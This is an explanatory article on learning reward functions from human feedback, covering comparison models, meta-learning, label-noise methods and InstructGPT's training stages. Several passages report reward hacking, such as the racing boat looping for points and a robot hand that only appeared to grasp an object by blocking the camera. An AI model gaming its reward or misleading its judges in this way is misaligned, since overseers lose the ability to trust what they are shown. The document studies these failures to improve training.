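# Learning Rewards from Human Feedback, and What Meta-Learning Changes

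## Why rewards are hard to write down, and what feedback and meta-learning offer

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains software to behave as people want when nobody can spell out in code what that is. People judge samples of the software's behaviour. A second program learns to predict their judgements, and its predictions serve as the score that training tries to raise. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the idea to two independent papers from 2011. RLHF became widely known after 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to video games and simulated robots, and it is now a standard stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

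The main resource that learning from human feedback requires is people's time. One way to reduce the time needed is meta-learning, which trains a system on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from little data.

### Agents, policies and rewards

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment, one step at a time. At each step it receives an observation (the pixels of a game screen, say, or the joint angles of a robot), takes an action, and receives a number, the reward. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy, usually a neural network that gives each possible action a probability. The reward function is the rule that produces the numbers. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return, which is the sum of the rewards along a whole run of behaviour, or trajectory:

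$$R(\tau) = \sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the environment at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. Language models fit a simpler version of this scheme, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe for statisticians in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The prompt is the state, the whole response is the action, the model is the policy, and the model receives a single reward for the finished response.

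This procedure takes account of the designer's intent only through the reward function. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how this can go wrong in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most players take the aim to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect the aim well enough and used it as the reward. The trained boat settled in a lagoon, where it circled widely and knocked over the same three targets again and again, timing each loop to their reappearance. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players. This is usually called reward hacking, meaning behaviour that scores well on the reward used in training but not on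 what the designers meant that reward to measure.

An untrained agent almost never reaches the finish line, so the obvious fix of rewarding only a finished race would give it almost nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, but as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, an agent may collect each of these without ever achieving the goal. The boat's targets were a fairly ordinary example, and the game's makers had placed them for sensible reasons.

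### Judging what one cannot specify

Outside games, a task often has no score to use as the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to scramble an egg. The reward has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear what function of camera pixels and joint angles would separate a well-scrambled egg from a burnt or spilled one, though a person watching could easily tell them apart.

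Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, make this gap the basis of a research programme. Users, on their account, have only an implicit understanding of what they want, and the programme assumes that for many tasks it is easier to evaluate an outcome than to produce the right behaviour. They treat this as an assumption and give a case where it fails. To judge whether "yes" is the correct answer to a hard question, one has to know the answer, so judging is as much work as answering. (Asking for an explanation helps, since checking an explanation is typically easier than finding one.)

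Christiano and colleagues have people judge a small sample of behaviour, then use the judgements to train a reward model that scores everything else. They rule out having a person give every reward directly because the systems they had in mind need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which would take up too much of the person's time. With their method, someone who sees that the egg is good also doesn't need to work out which of several thousand small movements made it so, because the reinforcement learning algorithm does that.

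### Scores, demonstrations, corrections and comparisons

The most direct judgement a person can give is a score, such as a number from 1 to 10. Scores are informative because they show how much better one performance is than another, but they are hard to keep steady. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) lists poor calibration, inconsistency between annotators and bias from the order in which examples appear, and adds that scoring takes more mental effort than comparing.

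In a demonstration, a person performs the task instead of giving numbers, and the learner either copies the behaviour or infers a reward function that would explain it. This would probably have been enough for the boat race, as OpenAI noted, because nearly all human players head for the finish. But it requires someone who can do the task, and nobody can demonstrate good walking for a robot with many joints and a very unhuman body. Kaufmann and colleagues add that systems trained this way struggle to outdo their demonstrators, and that people often do not demonstrate what they would want a machine to do. A person can also correct the agent's own attempt, perhaps by pushing a robot's arm to a better position. Corrections start from existing behaviour but still require effort and skill.

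Comparisons require much less of a person, who only has to watch two short clips or read two responses and pick the better one. Christiano and colleagues found that in some domains comparisons were easier for people to give than scores and just as useful for learning. With text, choosing between two answers is also much easier than writing an ideal one. But a choice between two options carries at most one bit of information and doesn't show how strong the person's preference was.

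Other kinds of feedback sometimes work better than comparisons. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback in ten environments, mostly walking robots and highway driving, and trained a reward model on each kind. Descriptions, which attach a value to a whole group of similar situations, generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked better for a swimming robot. But a program generated all this feedback from the true reward, so the results show how much each kind can convey when the source knows the right answer. A person asked to estimate the average value of a cluster of joint angles would very likely do worse. Comparisons became the usual choice largely because people with no training can supply them quickly and in bulk, an advantage the simulation doesn't measure.

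### From choices to numbers: the Bradley-Terry model

A comparison yields a choice and a reward function yields numbers, so something has to connect the two. Nearly all work in the field uses a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a hidden score and assumes that the chance of a person preferring A to B depends only on the difference:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

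The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88%, and 3 gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. When the options are video clips, $r(A)$ is the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps in the clip, so judgements of whole clips train a reward for single steps.

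The reward model is a neural network that outputs one number. For text, engineers commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its last layer. Training then looks for the parameters that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the loss

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}_i) - r(\text{rejected}_i)\big)$$

Suppose the model scores the response the person chose 1 point above the one they rejected. It then gives that choice a probability of 73%, and the pair adds $-\ln 0.73 = 0.31$ to the loss. The pair would add 0.69 if the scores were equal, and 1.31 if the model favoured the rejected response by 1 point. Each training step widens the gap in favour of the chosen response, and the size of the gradient with respect to that gap equals the probability the model gave to the rejected response. Pairs that the model already orders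 correctly and confidently therefore barely change it, while surprising choices change it a lot, including those that are surprising only because the person pressed the wrong key.

Since the formula contains only differences between rewards, adding 5 to every reward changes no prediction, and comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. The ambiguity is greater for language models because people compare responses to the same prompt, so the rewards for each prompt could be shifted by a different constant. Researchers fix the level by convention, and Christiano and colleagues shifted their rewards to an average of zero. The choice is harmless if every run lasts equally long. It matters a great deal if an agent can end a run early, because when all the rewards are below zero, stopping at once gives the highest return.

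The formula also uses how often people choose an option as a measure of how strongly they prefer it. Casper and colleagues give an example where this fails. Type A actions are always worth 1 to the evaluator. Type B actions are worth 10 when the evaluator recognises their value, which happens 40% of the time, and look worthless otherwise. The evaluator therefore chooses A in 60% of comparisons, and a fitted model gives A a reward about 0.4 higher than B's, although B is worth at least four times as much on average.

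### What meta-learning changes

A reward model that starts with no knowledge of a task has to learn the whole reward from such answers. Kaufmann and colleagues report data sets ranging from tens of labels in small studies to millions in large ones. But much of what a model learns from these answers also applies to other tasks, so a system could in principle learn that shared part once.

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains meta-learning with an imaginary robot chef. Kitchens differ in their layout and in where the pots are kept. Learning each one from scratch would be slow, and dangerous if the robot begins by moving at random. Meta-learning trains the robot across many kitchens, rather than training it in one and adjusting it afterwards. In each kitchen, it measures how well the robot does after a short period of adjustment, so training improves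 the robot's ability to adjust.

The family of kitchens is the task distribution, the long training across it is meta-training, and the brief learning in a new kitchen is adaptation. Methods differ in what they carry over from meta-training to adaptation. Some, such as MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning), learn starting parameters that a few further training steps can fit to the new task. Others learn a network that infers the task from the new data.

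A toy problem from the same survey shows how much experience meta-training can save. An agent starts at the centre of a circle and must reach a hidden point on the rim. An ordinary algorithm starting from scratch may need hundreds of thousands of steps to solve one such task, while a meta-trained agent needs a handful of attempts. Beck and colleagues give their agent rewards, but comparisons would also work. Suppose a person always prefers whichever of two runs ends nearer the goal. One well-chosen comparison rules out half the rim, and each further comparison rules out half of what is left, so after ten the goal lies within an arc of about a third of a degree. Ten answers could not describe an arbitrary reward over the whole plane, but they are enough here because meta-training has already settled everything except the goal's angle, and the person only has to pick out one task from a known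 family.

Meta-learning depends on the family of tasks used in training. If the new goal lies well outside the circle, the ten answers still lead to a point on the rim. A goal on the rim would have produced the same answers, so they can't reveal the mistake. Beck and colleagues name two general drawbacks, which are that meta-learning needs much more training data and loses generality on tasks unlike those in meta-training. They also observe that human effort shifts towards designing the training environments. The training tasks need rewards or preference labels too, and anyone who writes those rewards by hand faces the same difficulty as in the boat race, but at an earlier stage.

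One of OpenAI's 2016 proposals for the boat was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward from them, which would include finishing the race because most racing games reward it. OpenAI also warned that an agent trained on games with a small penalty for leaving the road might carry that small penalty into a setting where leaving the road is serious.

### Error, disagreement and bias

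Human feedback also contains mistakes, because annotators get tired, misread questions, or hurry when they are paid by the item. The Bradley-Terry model allows for wrong answers when two options are close, but gives them almost no probability when the options are far apart. People still make mistakes at some steady rate in those cases, so Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that any given answer is random. At a reward gap of 10, the plain formula gives a wrong answer a probability of about 1 in 22,000, and one such mistake adds 10 to the loss. With the 10% assumption, the probability of a wrong answer never falls below 5%, and the same mistake adds about 3.

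Random errors of this kind tend to cancel out as answers accumulate. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, one group training a summarising model found that discarding low-confidence labels generally did not help. Meta-learning loses some of this protection because it uses so few answers. In the circle problem, a wrong answer to the first comparison sends the search into the wrong half of the rim, and a learner that treats every answer as correct never returns to the right half.

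Disagreement between people can look just like random error in the data. Casper and colleagues cite agreement rates of 63% to 77% from three language model projects. Carelessness among hired annotators can't fully explain these rates, since the researchers in one of the projects agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Suppose that 70% of annotators always prefer short answers and 30% always prefer long ones. A single reward model trained on their comparisons scores short answers 0.85 higher, just as it would if every annotator chose the short answer 70% of the time. A policy trained to maximize that reward writes short answers for everybody. Collecting more comparisons from the same pool makes the estimate more precise but doesn't help the 30%. Recording who made each comparison would help, because each person could then be treated as a separate task. Researchers would still have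 to decide whether the model should estimate an average preference, a group's, an individual's, or some compromise among them, a question Liu and colleagues put ahead of any technical one.

Feedback is systematically biased when people err in the same direction. Kaufmann and colleagues report that people judging chatbot answers tend to favour an assertive tone over factual accuracy, because accuracy is hard to check without outside help. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand trained on feedback from evaluators who saw only a flat image of the scene. The hand learned to move between the viewer and the object, so that it appeared to be reaching for the object. A reward model trained on such feedback may predict human approval perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour. More feedback from the same people looking at the same image would not correct the error.

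Training also amplifies consistent bias in people's feedback, which it mostly does not do with scattered mistakes. A policy moves towards whatever earns reward, so if what people approve differs consistently from what they would want on reflection, the policy moves towards what they approve, and the harder it is trained, the further it goes. In the extreme case, called overoptimisation, the predicted reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Casper and colleagues accordingly class careless mistakes as a problem that better methods can reduce, and the fact that people can be misled as a limit of RLHF itself.

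## Simulated robots and Atari games taught by human comparisons

The system that Christiano and colleagues built in 2017 set the pattern for most later work on learning from comparisons, though it was not the first of its kind. In 2012, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag trained agents on comparisons of whole runs, and Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli used comparisons of short clips, made by a program instead of a person. Both groups worked on fairly small problems and used hand-picked features to describe each situation to the learner. Christiano and colleagues moved to simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games, where the learner's only input is pixels. They collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group but needed less than ten times as much human time, because each comparison covered a second or two of behaviour instead of a whole run.

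### The feedback loop

The system trains two neural networks, a policy and a reward model, using three processes. The first runs the policy and uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to raise the reward that the reward model predicts. The second picks pairs of clips from the recorded behaviour and shows them to a person to compare. The third refits the reward model to the person's answers and sends the updated model to the first process. The processes run at the same time without waiting for one another, so the policy keeps training while the person compares clips.

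The person presses an arrow key to choose the left clip, the right clip, "tie" or "can't tell". A tie counts as half a vote for each clip, and the system discards pairs that the person can't judge. The instructions asked people to pick the clip in which "better things happen" and to ignore how the agent had got into its situation. With very short clips, people spent most of their time working out what they were looking at. Beyond a certain length, the time they needed grew in proportion to the length of the clip, and the researchers chose the shortest length at which this happened. Single frames would have required many more comparisons for the same result.

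The reward model trains on the answers with the Bradley-Terry loss, assuming, as described earlier, that 10% of answers are random. It is an ensemble that averages the normalised outputs of three networks. Each network trains on its own random sample of the answers, drawn with replacement and as large as the full set. The sample leaves out about 37% of the answers, which the system uses to test whether the network has learned a pattern or only memorised its data. When a network does much worse on these answers than on those it trained on, the system strengthens a penalty on large weights.

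The system also uses the ensemble to choose which clips to show the person. It draws ten times as many candidate pairs as it needs, has each network predict the person's choice, and keeps the pairs on which the predictions vary most. If the three networks give the left clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of winning, at least two of them must be badly wrong, so the person's answer would be useful. If all three give it a 50% chance, the clips may be equally good, and the system skips the pair. Christiano and colleagues called this rule a crude approximation to asking the most useful question, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

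On the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons were of behaviour from the untrained policy. After that, the rate of comparisons roughly halved each time the amount of experience doubled. This gave the policy a usable reward early on and left some comparisons for behaviour that had not yet appeared.

Many benchmark tasks end a run when the robot falls over or the player dies, and an agent can learn a lot about the task from that alone. The researchers therefore removed these signals and blacked out the score on the game screens, so that the agent had to learn the goal from the human comparisons.

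### What the comparisons achieved

The tests covered eight simulated robot tasks, such as running, swimming and balancing a pole, and seven Atari games. Contractors received a one- or two-sentence description of each task, and for the games they first played for five minutes. They took three to five seconds per answer, for a total of 30 minutes to 5 hours per experiment. For comparison, the researchers trained other agents on simulated labels, which a program produced by checking which clip earned more true reward. They also trained agents directly on the true reward.

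With 700 labels, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward, although their training was less stable. With 1,400 simulated labels, they did slightly better than those agents, even though the labels contain only a fraction of the information in the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model assigns positive reward to behaviour that usually comes before a reward, so the agent gets useful signals sooner.

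The Atari games were harder. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 simulated labels were enough for the agent to match or nearly match its performance with the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert it approached that performance more slowly, and on SpaceInvaders and Breakout it improved a lot but never matched it. Human labellers gave 5,500 answers per game, which often trained the agent about as well as 40% fewer simulated labels. The researchers list several possible reasons, including labelling mistakes, disagreement between contractors, and uneven working hours that concentrated the labels in a few stages of training. On Qbert, the agent trained on human labels failed to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

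On two tasks, human labels worked better than simulated ones. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that acts at random rarely overtakes anyone and so rarely earns a point, but people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the contractors had instructions to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which turned out to be a good intermediate goal. Part of the human advantage on Ant therefore came from the instructions. Each human result comes from a single run, whereas the others are averages of three or five, so small differences between the two mean little.

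The researchers then taught behaviour for which no reward existed, making the comparisons themselves. A one-legged robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), this took about 70 hours of simulated practice. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function for the backflip by hand, and the robot trained on it did flip, but much less elegantly. A two-legged robot learned to run on one leg from 800 comparisons, and the Enduro car learned from about 1,300 to stay level with other cars instead of passing them.

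Some of this success came from using comparisons instead of scores. In one test, the researchers trained the reward model to predict the exact total reward of each clip. On the robot tasks this worked much worse than comparisons, even though the exact numbers contain more information. The rewards varied widely in size, which made them hard to predict, whereas with comparisons the model only has to predict which clip has the higher reward. On the Atari games, neither method was consistently better.

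Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. They concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns, since computing already cost nearly as much as the labels. That seems fair for a single game, but less convincing for a household robot that must learn hundreds of tasks.

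### Why the questions have to continue

In another test, the researchers collected all the labels at the start of training and none afterwards. The results were poor and sometimes bizarre. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and they played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of shots.

This happens because the labels come from early play. An untrained Pong player constantly misses the ball, so the early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad and presumably very little about how to win a point. The reward model therefore learns only part of the true reward. As the policy improves on that part, it reaches situations unlike any in the labelled clips, where the model's predictions are little more than guesses. If the person keeps comparing new clips during training, the endless volleys soon appear in them, and the person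 can prefer a clip in which the agent scores.

Further questions correct the reward model only if the person can see what is wrong. They could not have corrected the simulated hand mentioned earlier, which moved between the object and the camera and so only appeared to grasp it. OpenAI fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to make depth easy to judge, but that depended on researchers noticing the trick and understanding its cause. This is one of the earliest examples of a learned policy gaming its human judges. It required no intention to deceive, since moving in front of the object was probably easier to learn than grasping it and earned the same approval.

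### PEBBLE and the cost of harder tasks

Because the reward model keeps changing, Christiano and colleagues chose "on-policy" algorithms, which learn from the current policy's recent experience and then discard it. This avoids training on outdated rewards but wastes much of the experience. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) instead stores everything the agent has done and recalculates the reward for every stored step each time the reward model changes. An "off-policy" algorithm, which can learn from old experience, then trains on all of it.

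PEBBLE also changes what happens before the first question. A random policy mostly twitches, and a person can say little about which of two twitching robots is better. PEBBLE therefore begins with a period of exploration without any human input, in which the agent earns a reward for reaching unfamiliar states:

$$r^{\text{int}}(s_t) = \log \lVert s_t - s_t^{k} \rVert$$

Here $s_t^k$ is the $k$-th closest of the states the agent has already visited, so the reward is high when the agent is far from those states. By the time the person starts answering, the clips show a wide range of movements. In tests on a four-legged robot, recalculating old rewards improved performance a lot, and the exploration phase improved it further.

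With 1,400 simulated labels, PEBBLE matched an agent trained on the true reward on three walking and running tasks, while an updated version of the 2017 method fell short of its own true-reward counterpart. The researchers also provided some labels themselves, and 50 were enough to teach Hopper a backflip, compared with 900 in 2017. They also corrected a case of reward hacking, in which a simulated walker trained on the benchmark's own reward got top scores while using only one leg. With 200 human comparisons, it learned to walk on both.

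Lee and colleagues set far larger budgets for robot arms. They allowed 2,500 to 10,000 simulated labels for tasks such as closing a drawer or pressing a button, 25,000 for opening a drawer, and 50,000 for sweeping an object into a hole. They did not look for the smallest number that would work, so fewer may be enough. The 2017 contractors took three to five seconds per answer, and at that rate a person would need between 21 and 35 hours to give the 25,000 answers for opening a drawer. Labeling times like this are the main reason to reuse labels from earlier tasks.

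### Random errors

The simulated labels in these experiments were always correct. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of imperfect labels, using a simulated teacher that could be given one weakness at a time. One version gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, so it errs mostly on clips of similar quality. A short-sighted version gives more weight to the end of each clip. A fourth declares a tie when the clips are about equally good, and a fifth skips a pair when both clips are bad.

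PEBBLE and the updated 2017 method did reasonably well with teachers who were always right, and also with those who skipped pairs or declared ties. On the four-legged robot, allowing ties and skipped pairs led to better results than making the teacher choose a winner in every pair. But both methods often did badly with the two teachers that gave wrong answers. The effect of wrong answers varies a lot between tasks. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports PEBBLE's results with similar teachers, on a scale where 1 is the score of an agent trained on the true reward. Mistakes reduced PEBBLE's score from 0.87 to 0.82 on a running task, but from 0.94 to 0.55 in another test with 2,000 labels.

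Lee and colleagues also tried label smoothing, which treats each recorded answer as 95% certain, but it barely helped. They present this as following the 2017 system, but the two corrections work differently. At a reward gap of 10, a wrong answer adds about 3 to the loss with the 2017 system's 10% allowance and about 9.5 with smoothed labels. The weak result is therefore little evidence about how well the original correction works.

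A more active approach is to find the wrong answers and remove them. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) added a filter to PEBBLE that does this. Neural networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise exceptions, so if a partly trained reward model still gives an answer a low probability, that answer is more likely to be wrong. RIME measures how surprising an answer is as $-\ln p$, where $p$ is that probability.

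The filter needs a threshold, which RIME derives from the answers it already trusts. If the loss on correct answers is never above $\rho$, the model gives every correct answer a probability of at least $e^{-\rho}$. The opposite answer then has a probability of at most $1 - e^{-\rho}$, so its surprise is at least

$$-\ln(1 - e^{-\rho}) \approx -\ln \rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

RIME adds a margin to this threshold. The margin is wide early in training, when the model may give even correct answers a low probability, and shrinks later. RIME trains on answers below the threshold and ignores most of those above it. On a walking task the threshold settled at 0.97, so RIME ignored answers to which the model gave a probability between 0.1% and 38%. It reverses answers with a probability below 0.1%, assuming that the person meant the opposite.

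A filter like this can reinforce its own mistakes. If the reward model starts out wrong, it rejects correct labels and then trains on what remains. RIME reduces this risk by first training the reward model to predict the exploration reward, so it does not start from random values. With 30% wrong labels on the walking task, removing this step lowered the score from 741 to 457.

The table shows how results from Cheng and colleagues change as the share of wrong labels rises, with the total number of simulated labels fixed. The Walker and Quadruped scores are out of 1,000, and the other two rows show success rates. All figures are averages of five runs.

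| Task and number of labels | Method | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 500 | PEBBLE | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, 2,000 | PEBBLE | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | RIME | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press, 10,000 | PEBBLE | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| | RIME | 99.9% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer, 20,000 | PEBBLE | 37% | 20% | 16% |
| | RIME | 47% | 41% | 2% |

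When 20% of the labels are wrong, a robot trained with the filter learns to press the button, while one trained without it mostly fails. At 30% errors, the filter still helps on Walker and Button Press, but RIME does the same as PEBBLE or worse on Quadruped and Hammer. More labels help RIME much more than PEBBLE. Doubling the labels at 30% errors raised RIME's success rate on Button Press from 39% to 80%, but raised PEBBLE's only from 18% to 22%.

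High error rates greatly increase the number of answers needed. If people answer wrongly 30% of the time, right answers lead by 70 to 30, a margin of 40 points. The margin falls to 20 points at 40% errors and 10 points at 45%. The number of answers needed to distinguish a margin from chance grows roughly with the inverse square of the margin, so 40% errors require about four times as many answers as 30%, and 45% errors about sixteen times as many. Consistent with this, RIME scored 164 on Walker with 1,000 labels and 45% errors, and only 313 with 10,000 labels at the same error rate. But on a running task, 10,000 labels with 40% errors gave a slightly lower score than 1,000 with 35%, although by this estimate 2,250 should have been enough to match it. The filter seems to stop working as the error rate approaches a half, because the reward model never becomes accurate enough to identify the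 wrong answers.

Newer methods tolerate more random errors in the labels. In *TREND*, Huang, Levy and colleagues (2025) train three reward models. Each picks the 60% of labels that best match its own predictions and passes them to the next model as training data, so a model that has learned the wrong rewards doesn't choose what it trains on. TREND also starts the policy from one to three expert demonstrations. With 40% of labels wrong, it reached success rates of about 80% to 90% on robot arm tasks, including opening a drawer. Older methods given the same demonstrations did far worse, so the demonstrations alone don't explain the result. But the demonstrations require someone who can perform the task, which comparisons were meant to avoid.

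*Similarity as Reward Alignment* (Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz, 2025) describes a method that learns what preferred clips have in common and rewards behaviour for resembling it, instead of trying to judge individual labels. A single wrong label therefore has little influence. In tests where the agent learned only from recorded behaviour, the researchers found the method more stable than earlier ones across a range of label error rates.

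With enough labels, random errors may matter much less. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes a test with 300,000 comparisons, in which 33.6% of the labels were randomly changed. The results still followed the scaling pattern that the paper's theory predicts for perfect labels, though the fit was slightly looser. But the theory requires more comparisons for the pattern to hold when labels contain random errors, so the result offers little reassurance for a robot task with a few hundred answers from one person.

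### Errors that follow a pattern

Nearly all these tests flip labels at random, but people don't make mistakes at random. Cheng and colleagues also ran a test with five students who knew nothing about robotics. Each student spent about five minutes giving 100 answers to teach Hopper a backflip. Nearly 40% of the answers disagreed with the backflip reward that the 2017 researchers had written by hand. In the simulations, a similar error rate badly hurt performance even with 1,000 labels. RIME still learned to do consecutive backflips from the students' answers, while PEBBLE did much worse.

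One likely explanation is that the students' mistakes fell mostly on close pairs, where a wrong answer does little harm. Another is that students who disagreed with the handwritten reward may sometimes have been right, since that reward produced a clumsier flip than human judgement did.

The same doubt applies to a result in *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026). In two data sets of a simulated hand handling a pen, people's labels contradicted the true reward 60% and 55% of the time, more often than the 50% expected from random answers. The paper attributes its method's weak results on those tasks to extreme noise in the labels. But unless the rates are a fluke of small samples, they suggest that people were consistently judging something other than what the reward measures. Averaging more of their answers would then make the reward model fit that other criterion more closely.

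*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) tested errors of this kind. Its simulated teachers make mistakes that depend on what the clips show. Some err more often when two clips look alike, some when the robot's joints strain much harder in one clip than in the other, and some on exactly the pairs where the reward model's predictions are least certain. The share of wrong labels ranged from 10% to 40%. In some settings RIME's performance dropped sharply, and in most of them methods with no filter did better.

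The filter fails because it flags answers that don't fit the pattern in the data, and these errors are part of the pattern. A reward model can learn that the teacher tends to choose wrongly when joint effort is high, and the correct answers then fit the pattern worse than the wrong ones. But such errors aren't always harder to catch, and on the walking task RIME coped better with mistakes linked to joint effort than with random ones.

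Replacing the human teacher with an AI model does not remove the problem. When Huang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, compare images of the robot arm, up to 40% of its labels were wrong. Newer models probably judge images more accurately, but Li and colleagues found that the errors of the AI labellers they tested also depended on what the clips showed. A filter designed for random errors would tend to miss these.

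## Language model assistants trained on human rankings

Researchers could check most of the robots and game-playing agents against a true reward, but no formula measures the quality of writing. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied the comparison method to writing short summaries of posts on the forum Reddit. Earlier systems mostly learned by imitating human-written summaries. Imitation penalises a made-up fact no more than an unexpected synonym, and it reproduces careless examples along with good ones. The usual automatic score, ROUGE, counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a human-written one. It agreed with human judges about 57% of the time on summaries from models trained by imitation, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on those from models trained with human feedback.

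The OpenAI group collected 64,832 comparisons and trained language models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). People preferred the smaller model's summaries to the ones the posters had written 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times its size that had only learned by imitation. Part of the gain came from the models trained with feedback writing longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' about 65% of the time.

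Stiennon and colleagues put much of their work into getting consistent comparisons. In a similar project in 2019, labellers had given high marks to summaries that the researchers thought were fairly poor. Stiennon's team wrote detailed instructions, answered labellers' questions in a shared chat room, and kept checking the labellers' choices against their own. The training set took thousands of hours of labelling.

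### The three stages of InstructGPT

Two years later, OpenAI applied the same method to almost anything its customers typed. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) started from GPT-3, a family of language models trained to predict the next word of internet text. Such a model may continue a request instead of carrying it out. When the researchers asked GPT-3 in French for a short story about a frog that travels to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. InstructGPT, the version they trained with human feedback, wrote the story.

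The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates demonstrations. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors who did well on a screening test that measured, among other things, how often their rankings matched the researchers'. The contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, most of which they had also written, and OpenAI then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers.

In the second stage, the contractors ranked four to nine responses to each of 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, and the researchers trained a reward model on the rankings. Ranking saves time, because an ordering of four responses contains six comparisons and an ordering of nine contains 36. But the comparisons within one ranking overlap heavily. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons together, the reward model began to memorise its data after one pass, so they processed all the comparisons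 for a prompt in one training step. The reward model had 6 billion parameters and used the Bradley-Terry loss described earlier. A version with 175 billion could predict the rankings better, but its training was unstable, and the researchers used the 6-billion-parameter model for policies of every size.

The third stage is reinforcement learning. The policy, which starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, writes a response to a customer's prompt, and the reward model scores it. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy, then makes high-scoring responses more likely. This stage used 31,000 prompts and about 256,000 responses, none of which had human labels.

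People can then rank the improved policy's responses and repeat the process, but most of the InstructGPT comparisons used responses from models whose only fine-tuning was supervised. Late in training, the policy could therefore write responses unlike any that people had ranked. The endless volleys in Pong arose in the same way, because the labels covered only the policy's earlier behaviour.

### The KL penalty

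InstructGPT's main protection against this is a cost on moving away from the fine-tuned model. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that makes the following average as large as possible:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is a response written by the policy, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the fine-tuned model. The logarithm measures how much more probable the response has become since training began, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, so the penalty is called the KL penalty.

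Suppose someone asks how to remove a coffee stain. Response A is a plain answer, close to what the fine-tuned model would have written. Response B is longer and full of reassurance. The reward model scores B higher, but B is much further from the fine-tuned model's style.

| | Reward | Log ratio | Net reward at β = 0.02 | Net reward at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.0 | 5 | 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9 | 2.0 − 0.5 = 1.5 |
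| Response B | 3.0 | 40 | 3.0 − 0.8 = 2.2 | 3.0 − 4.0 = −1.0 |

B wins under the weak penalty and A under the strong one, and the result changes at a $\beta$ of about 0.029. If B is 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), a log ratio of 40 means that the policy makes each token about 1.5 times as probable as before, on average. InstructGPT used a $\beta$ of 0.02, but how strong a penalty that is depends on the scale of the reward model's scores.

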